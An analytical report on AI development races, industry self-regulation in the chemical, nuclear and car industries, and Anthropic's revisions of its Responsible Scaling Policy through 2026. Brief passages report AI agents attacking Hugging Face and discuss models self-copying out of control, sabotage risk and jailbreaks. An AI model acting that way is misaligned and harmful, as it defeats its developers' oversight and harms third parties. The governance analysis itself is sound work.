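Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study promises directly in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using an evolutionary model. Players in a population of 100 meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculating the best move.

Each pair races for a large prize. A safe player pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player pays nothing and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main example, but may lose everything in a disaster if it wins. With the prize much larger than the income along the way, the results fall into three zones:

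- If the chance of disaster is below about 33%, unsafe development pays better for the group as well as for the individual, because the prize comes sooner.
- Between about 33% and 78%, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe players take the prize from safe ones and their strategy spreads.
- Above about 78%, safety wins without help.

A regulator that punished all unsafe conduct would improve outcomes in the middle zone but suppress useful risk-taking in the low-risk zone. To avoid suppressing it, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues instead let players decide before each race whether to commit to safety, and the commitment binds only if both agree. A player that refuses may develop unsafely without punishment, but players who wanted a commitment then develop unsafely too, so refusing brings no advantage over them.

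Without a sanction, a dishonest player can sign the agreement, let its partner proceed carefully, and race ahead to the prize. Han and colleagues therefore allow the honest partner or an outside institution to slow the violator down. In their main case, the sanction cuts the violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe player. If the honest partner can impose it with little loss of its own speed, players who commit and punish dominate much of the middle zone, while open risk-takers still dominate where the risk is low. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the violator, some dishonest signers survive.

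Han and colleagues conclude that sanctions are essential. A commitment backed by sanctions is closer to a contract than a pledge. A company is free not to sign it, but the penalty for breaking it is severe enough to make the company lose the race. Han and colleagues suggest that loss of reputation could in principle play the same role, but this would work only if the harm to the company exceeded its gain from cutting corners.

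The warning about over-regulation deserves more caution because, in the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, which loses its winnings. If disasters also harmed people outside the race, the range of conditions in which unsafe development benefits everyone would be smaller, and for catastrophic risks it might disappear.

### When a safety floor backfires, and when it helps

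A badly placed rule can also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that share the revenue from a product rather than compete. One makes a general-purpose model, and the other, a specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the final product, so customers pay for safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose that they split the revenue equally:

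1. With no rule, each company adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.
2. A regulator now requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. This looks harmless, since the product already exceeds it.
3. The model maker realises that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, and stops investing in safety. Its profit rises to 0.245.
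4. The specialist does all the work and keeps about 0.005, just enough to stay in business. Safety has fallen from 0.50 to 0.49.

With this equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect and leaves the product exactly at the floor, so the drop can be larger. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the model maker then earns more by continuing to invest. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form in which both companies get part of the revenue has some weak floor on the specialist that backfires.

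Now suppose the regulator sets a floor for each company, requiring the model maker to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1. Safety doubles from its original level to 1, and both companies earn more under the rule, 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 each instead of 0.1875.

The two companies could not have achieved this with a promise. If the model maker invested 0.5 on trust, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25, bringing the total to 0.75. The specialist would then earn 0.3125 and the model maker 0.125, which is less than the model maker earned with no agreement. Knowing this, the model maker would not invest. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device because it lets each company rely on the other's effort. They suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

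The finding counts against weak rules that apply only to those who use or adapt a model, not against rules for the frontier developers who make it. The gain in profit, however, depends on customers paying for safety. If they don't, as may be the case for safeguards that protect people other than the customer, a minimum safety standard could still make a product safer, but the companies would have no reason to welcome it.

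### If the assumptions fail

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard and agree on it. If instead the true hazard is 0.9 but one of the two firms believes it is 0.3, that firm expects a payoff of 0.435 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it races. Its rival, which is level with it in the race, cannot reduce the risk by holding back, so one optimistic firm is enough to end voluntary restraint. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change behaviour even without a new legal duty, provided the optimistic firm accepts it.

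People may not respond to known risks as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Among the 338 participants analysed, unsafe choices were about as common with a 60% maximum as with a 90% maximum, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest predictor was whether the opponent had just chosen the unsafe option.

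The researchers had not planned the analysis of opponents' moves in advance. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Individuals in a short game are also a poor stand-in for companies with boards and safety teams. Still, if developers react more to each other than to the danger, rising risk may not produce the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh's theorem implies, and developers could copy a shortcut they see another company take.

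In their model, safety progress comes from outside the labs and continues at the same rate during a pause. In practice, developers do much of the research themselves, and some of it may require access to the newest models. If slower development reduced g from 0.9 to 0.5, both cutoffs in the worked example would rise fivefold, and pacing would become much harder to sustain. Safety progress can also lead labs to develop faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their old pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

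Finally, a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model always ruins the firms that caused it, but many serious harms would not ruin the firms responsible. OpenAI, for example, stayed in business after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If the hazard were 0.9 but only one disaster in three ended the developers' profits, the firms would act as though it were 0.3, and they would race. Liability or fines for harm to others would raise the hazard that firms take into account. Large enough penalties could make voluntary restraint profitable even if the law prescribed no safeguards.

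## What happened in other industries that regulated themselves

Older industries can supply the real-world data that the mathematical models lack. In the United States, chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies each wrote their own safety rules after a disaster. European carmakers promised to cut emissions when they faced the threat of a law. The chemical industry offers the best statistical evidence because some companies joined its scheme and others did not.

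### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

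The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits. It required members to keep reducing waste, for example, but a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, and each chief executive signed a yearly report to the association. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks give developers similar discretion.

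*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the code worked. American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and King and Lenox used these reports to study 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

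Members of the programme were on average larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than others in the same branch of the industry. From 1990 to 1996, they also improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all differences between firms that stayed constant over time, but this method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. There is therefore only weak evidence that the programme did harm, but firmer evidence that it did no good.

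The industry's total toxic emissions fell by almost half over the decade, so members could truthfully claim great progress. But after 1989, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among firms outside the programme and by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public pressure onto non-members.

They explain the poor result by free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. A heavy polluter had a lot to gain from joining, because membership made it look like its more careful competitors. It could adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts, since nobody checked. If it then had an accident, it could cite its membership to show that it had followed accepted practice. Without the code, companies would have responded to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could have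 learned from the differences.

The members were also protecting their industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve by changing what people think as well as what its members do. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how much one chemical company's accident harmed other companies. This harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the companies founded their self-regulatory institution. The industry's reputation thus seems to have gained some protection even though members did not cut pollution any faster.

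### Less success with pollution than with accidents

Companies that volunteer may differ from the rest in ways that also affect pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) corrected for this by using factors that influence whether a company joins Responsible Care but should not otherwise affect the plant under study. In an example from an earlier version of the study, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join, which would also bring the owner's Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure would not directly change how the Louisiana plant runs.

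Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of progress. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

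The same programme does appear to have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers the same years and estimates that the programme prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When members are instead matched with similar non-members, the estimate falls to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year.

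A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If the same holds for AI, voluntary practice should do more to prevent theft of a developer's model weights than to protect other people from what customers do with the model.

The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, tried to repair the programme by requiring certification by outside auditors from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and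 found no significant effect on accidents.

These results suggest that an auditor who checks whether a company has the required procedures may not change its emissions. They don't prove that the auditors achieved nothing, since their effect could have been too small for the statistics to detect. The auditors AI companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord could face the same problem if they examine only internal controls.

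The industry's own figures don't settle the matter either. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. As the 1990s showed, a fall among members means little without a comparison to the trend among other firms.

### Programmes with a government behind them

Governments also run voluntary programmes, and the evidence on them is mixed. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to join 33/50, a programme that aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and then by 50%. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participants had reduced their releases more than non-participants, but later studies found little evidence that the programme caused the difference. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers call voluntary pollution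 programmes effective, while others call them useless or even harmful.

In *Reality Check* (2007), Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected evaluations of voluntary environmental programs in the United States, Europe and Japan. The programs typically improved results by about 5% compared with what would have happened anyway. A gain of that size is worth having for pollution, particularly if it is cheap, but cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 5% would leave nearly all of the danger in place.

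However, such comparisons can miss part of the benefit. If companies clean up because they fear a law that would bind everyone, those outside the programme will clean up too, and the difference between the two groups will understate the threat's effect.

In a 2010 article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined the government's role in self-regulation. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to find and disclose their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it.

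Regular inspection seems to help, but a direct threat may lead companies to make promises for show. This complicates Ayres and Braithwaite's case for responsive regulation. It also suggests that a pledge an AI developer signs mainly to placate a government would be a poor guide to its conduct unless inspections follow.

### The European carmakers' promise

In 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about 25% below the 1995 level. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009. Unlike Responsible Care, these agreements set a numerical target and a deadline, and an official test measured each model's emissions.

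The carmakers missed the target. New cars sold in the European Union in 2008 emitted about 154 grams per kilometre on average, so the industry had made roughly two thirds of the reduction it needed. The target applied to the association as a whole and no company had a binding share of it, so a manufacturer that sold heavier and more powerful cars could leave the remaining reductions to its competitors.

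The Commission concluded in 2007 that the voluntary approach would fall short, and the EU adopted a binding regulation in 2009. The regulation set an average of 130 grams, with full compliance from 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars. A company that missed its target had to pay up to €95 per excess gram for every car it sold. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early.

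Some of that success appeared only in the laboratory tests that produced the figures. The gap between test results and emissions on the road grew considerably over the same period. Penalties gave manufacturers a reason to lower their test results, including in ways that did not lower actual emissions by as much. AI developers could respond similarly to a rule that tied penalties to a fixed set of safety tests.

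Still, the failed promise gave legislators an agreed measure and ten years of data, so nobody could seriously dispute that the industry had missed its target. The law came 11 years after the promise, which is a long time in AI development.

### The nuclear operators' institute

Part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A presidential commission called for strict standards from the federal regulator and told the nuclear industry to set and police its own "standards of excellence" as well. Two months later, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

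Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, tells the history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considers it a surprising success. His title refers to the risk that a serious accident at the worst plant could ruin even the best-run company. Before 1979, he writes, each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill drew on his work when it considered whether oil companies should have a similar body.

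According to the National Commission, INPO inspects every nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the inspectors are permanent staff, and another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other power companies for that one inspection. The team spends about two weeks on data the plant supplied, two weeks at the site, and a week or two on its report. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it can hire people who understand what they are inspecting.

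INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president meets privately with the chief executives of all the companies and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but when the National Commission reported, no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Insurance adds a financial incentive to the embarrassment. The companies insure their plants against damage and lost power through a mutual insurer, which charges lower premiums for sites with good grades. No company had tried to leave INPO, but one that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover.

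Executives from leading chemical firms also pressed laggards at association meetings, but they were discussing grades that companies had given themselves, while the nuclear executives hear the findings of people who have spent two weeks inside the plant. The nuclear arrangement also fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that restraint depends on how soon rivals learn of each other's conduct, because every company sees the others' grades, although the public never does.

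The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), not INPO, has the legal power to close a plant. The two worked together in the case that established INPO's authority. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown, and a panel convened by INPO harshly criticised the owner's plan for restarting the plant. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

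Critics think the regulator came to rely too much on the industry, a form of regulatory capture. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the advocacy group POGO, quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". But an earlier report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

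The auditors found that the NRC had reduced its own oversight in two ways. In 1982 it cut one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. In about a dozen cases over two years, it also decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the companies. The NRC's notices are public and INPO's are confidential, so the public lost information. INPO argued that publicity would make plant staff less candid with its inspectors.

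GAO also describes a failed inspection at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the NRC sent a team in the summer of 1984 to examine how well management controlled operations. A series of equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the plant's feedwater system. The inspection programme focused on management controls and had not detected the potential for failures on that scale, and the NRC replaced such reviews with inspections that followed one safety system from design to testing. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedures could similarly miss a faulty safeguard.

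American nuclear plants did become safer. The National Commission reports fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. How much of this INPO caused is harder to say, because every nuclear operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the regulator was active throughout. The case for INPO therefore rests on a detailed history, without the kind of comparison between thousands of member and non-member plants that supports the case against Responsible Care. If the nuclear industry had published only its own trend, as the chemical industry did, a sceptic could object in both cases that the trend doesn't show the programme caused the improvement.

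### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for success

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which Andrew King reflects on his research, names outside coercion and impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes. It says they also need a forum where members can negotiate new rules. The nuclear and chemical cases suggest further conditions, which frontier AI meets unevenly.

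Self-regulation in AI has the advantage of involving few companies. Only about a dozen have safety frameworks, whereas INPO had to bring together 26 power companies in 2010, and Responsible Care had between 130 and 160 participating firms in the 1990s. But King and Lenox, citing Rees, note that government regulation had reduced economic competition among the nuclear companies. A power company that closed a reactor for repairs was unlikely to lose its customers to a company in the next state, but an AI developer that holds back a model may well lose some.

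The nuclear companies lent each other their best people because they expected an accident at one to hurt them all. It is less clear whether AI developers share a reputation in this way. According to Nash, trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. A disaster at one AI company could lead to laws that bind all of them. But a company that presents itself as more careful than others might gain customers from a rival's accident, and would then have less reason to help the rival improve.

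Frontier AI does worst on observable performance. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care only because a law already required factories to publish their emissions, and they doubted that anyone could do the same study in most industries. Outsiders have scored AI developers on how far they kept their pledges, but these scores are closer to a count of management practices than to a measurement of pollution. Mandatory incident reports would help, although they would provide little information about a type of accident that has never happened.

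The power to expel a member matters only if membership is valuable. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, suggests that voluntary compliance by the majority may depend on forcing the code on a minority of free riders. The planned Standards Authority for frontier AI could punish its members, but a developer facing a serious penalty might leave. A nuclear company that left its industry's body would endanger its insurance. Ball's proposal for protection from lawsuits would make membership of an AI body similarly valuable. Large customers could also make it valuable by refusing to buy from companies outside the body. Antitrust law may limit the penalties, as it did for the chemical association.

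A standards body also needs some independence from the industry's lobbyists. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while it campaigned against costly regulation. One industry representative told the National Commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost any operator could easily achieve. The government then copied them into its own rules. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists its exclusive focus on nuclear safety among the reasons it succeeded. AI companies that want a credible Standards Authority would do well to keep it out of politics.

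INPO was backed by a regulator that could close plants and kept its own inspectors at them. Rees called this regulator the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". No American agency has comparable powers over frontier models under published rules, though state laws on safety frameworks provide weaker backing.

Voluntary schemes have failed badly where the government relied on them instead of regulating. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices. American electricity companies persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons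 of the ash.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs. An inspector who finds a faulty valve at one plant can warn every other plant with the same valve, and the warning will still be useful years later. When the National Commission asked whether a body like INPO would suit the oil industry, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, replied that his companies kept moving to new environments and introducing new technologies. His objection applies more strongly to AI, because a developer may replace a model several times within INPO's two-year inspection cycle, and the new model may have abilities that inspectors have never assessed.

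An AI inspectorate would probably have to work inside the companies continuously, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants, and it would see trade secrets. INPO's inspectors come from other power companies, which works partly because those companies hardly compete. An AI developer would be reluctant to let a competitor's engineers examine its next model for five weeks, so an AI inspectorate would have to rely less on borrowed experts and more on permanent staff or independent evaluators.

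A deeper difference is that nuclear engineers know what they are trying to prevent. They can measure a worker's exposure to radiation, count emergency shutdowns and test whether a cooling system works. Carmakers and regulators agreed to measure emissions in grams per kilometre. AI companies have no agreed equivalent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, use different baselines. If an AI company were graded a 4 in front of other AI chief executives, it could reasonably dispute what the grade meant.

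INPO and Responsible Care also began after accidents that their industries survived. The companies did not have to estimate how likely a disaster was, because one had just happened. AI developers have had smaller incidents, and they still disagree about how large the worst risks are. Until they agree, a joint inspectorate could start with what experts already know how to check, such as whether an intruder can reach the model weights, whether staff can shut down a model that misbehaves, and how quickly a company reports problems to the others.

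## How developers rewrote their safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

AI developers publish their safety frameworks, and some leave the old versions online. Anthropic lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy from September 2023 to July 2026. Readers can compare them to see which promises the company added, loosened or dropped, and often what reason it gave. The texts are weaker evidence of how a company behaves, since it may fall short of a strict policy or do more than a lax one requires.

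### The pause commitment of 2023

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Each level had its own security measures and conditions for deployment. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them.

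The company also set out how a pause would start. Staff would test a model at least every three months, and each time its effective compute (computing power combined with improvements in training methods) grew fourfold. They would design the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold margin before the danger. If a model failed a test and the next level's security was not ready, training would stop while they investigated. If the model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford these measures.

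In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out using a competitor's dangerous model to justify a dangerous model of its own, because that could start a "race to the bottom". Another passage allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. An ordinary commercial rival with poor safeguards would hardly have met that description. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

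### Looser rules in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, from October 2024, broadened the exception considerably. As worded in version 2.2, it allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This largely reversed the 2023 footnote. The new exception was also in a footnote, while the pause commitment stayed in the main text, and many readers seem to have noticed only the commitment.

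Other changes in version 2.0 came from a year of trying to follow version 1.0. Anthropic admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six because the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and the new version dropped the margin because nobody could yet calculate it with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

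Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, and a three-day delay gave it little reason to hide anything, even though rewriting a rule after breaking it looks suspicious. The new version also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and formal reports on capabilities and safeguards. But it mostly replaced numbers and named tests with judgements, which are harder for an outsider to check.

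*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the two versions, found a less obvious loss in the new rules, which covered only security. The old rules on "containment" were meant to cover a model copying itself out of the company's control as well as someone stealing it, although at ASL-3 they did little about self-copying.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, while version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came much more from large numbers of users getting around its filters than from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may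 well be right, but Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into use that same month, so it narrowed the standard just before having to meet it.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 omitted that commitment. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this its biggest change.

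Version 2.2 had also required protection against theft by state-level attackers for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. This corresponds roughly to the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Version 3.0 made this protection a recommendation for the whole industry instead. Version 2.2 also included a promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, but that promise no longer appears among the governance commitments in the current version, 3.4.

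Anthropic also dropped an obligation when it could barely show that the obligation did not apply. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would oblige the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from a model with goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one. It had not avoided all scrutiny, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it considered the model below the original threshold.

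Version 3.0 also dropped radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks from the list of risks. Cyberattacks had been under assessment but had no threshold of their own. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals. OpenAI kept its threshold for cyberattacks.

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, and it kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous reporting channel and the yearly outside review of procedures. The change applied to future models. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors were careless. Now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

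Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead is one of three in the current version that depend on competitors. The second applies if there is strong evidence that all the other leading developers can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match them, and will delay its own models until it does. The third applies if one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a condition applies.

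In exchange for the commitments it dropped, the company promised more disclosure:

- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes an assessment of the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk.
- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress in public, but the goals are not hard commitments.
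- **External review.** An outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions.

If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' models are dangerous too, its Risk Report must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The reasoning behind the old exception, previously in a footnote, is now part of the normal procedure for approving models, which makes it easier to use and easier for outsiders to see.

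The rules for external reviewers are fairly strict. Reviewers may have no financial stake in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The conditions that trigger a review are weaker, because "highly capable" is a very high threshold and Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether the redactions are significant.

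### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that capability thresholds turned out to be less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty about the risk was a poor argument for persuading governments and competitors to do the same.

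Its second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. In its original plan, Anthropic had assumed that by the time models became very dangerous, the danger would be obvious and governments would help. The third reason was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND describes its fifth security level as "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

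These reasons support different parts of the rewrite. The difficulty of interpreting tests is a good argument for replacing fixed thresholds with reasoned assessments, but not for going ahead when an assessment comes out badly. Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In the models of racing, whether slowing down alone is pointless depends partly on how large the danger is. The third reason is strongest for the fifth security level, but Anthropic also moved the fourth level into its recommendations, and the RAND passage Anthropic quotes does not describe that level as impossible.

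The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have triggered a pause or very expensive safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic had difficulty ruling out the research threshold, which shows how much room there was for judgement. Removing the penalty should make the company more honest in its risk assessments, but those assessments should also have less effect on what it does.

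Anthropic also claims some success for the earlier versions. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed classifiers that filter out dangerous material about weapons. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have become as good at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without something like the policy, because the work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. The policy's influence on these frameworks and laws is hard to judge, since METR was promoting the idea to several companies at once. The classifiers are better evidence of the policy's effect, because Anthropic can point to a requirement, a deadline and a product that followed.

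### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive defended the change in an interview with *Time*, asking why the company should "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics replied that Anthropic had already made exactly such a commitment. One recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. By June 2026, Anthropic was publicly advocating an option to pause AI development, and Fortune (2026) observed that the company had only recently dropped its own pledge to do something similar.

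Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, replies that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for these policies. He had hoped they would push companies to build safeguards, give regulators tested practices to adopt, and create agreement about the risks. METR had recommended from the beginning that the policies include an escape clause in case competitors were careless. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of having bound itself, and he wishes the first version of its policy had not given that impression. He argues that in the current political climate, a company that paused alone would look alarmist and would mainly help its rivals. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he does not think anyone can define them well enough in advance to commit to it.

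The text of version 1.0 mostly supports the critics' account. It stated the pause commitment plainly, ruled out using competitors as an excuse, and allowed only a narrow emergency exception. Anthropic could have adopted METR's broader escape clause in 2023 but did not. The company reserved the right to update the policy with the board's approval, but it told readers to expect most updates to be "incremental". Karnofsky's account fits the versions from October 2024 onward much better.

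Anthropic kept its promise to apply the ASL-3 requirements, which it called "difficult, binding constraints" in 2023. It put them in place when it could no longer rule out that a model needed them, though with the narrower security standard. It withdrew its promises about later levels before they had forced it to stop anything. Anyone who relied on those promises, for example when deciding whether to work there, still has a fair complaint. A commitment gives outsiders little protection if the company can cancel it once it becomes hard to keep, even if the company made it sincerely.

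Williams and Freund, both at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reacted negatively at first but became more favourable. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about the risks, which is the option they prefer. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

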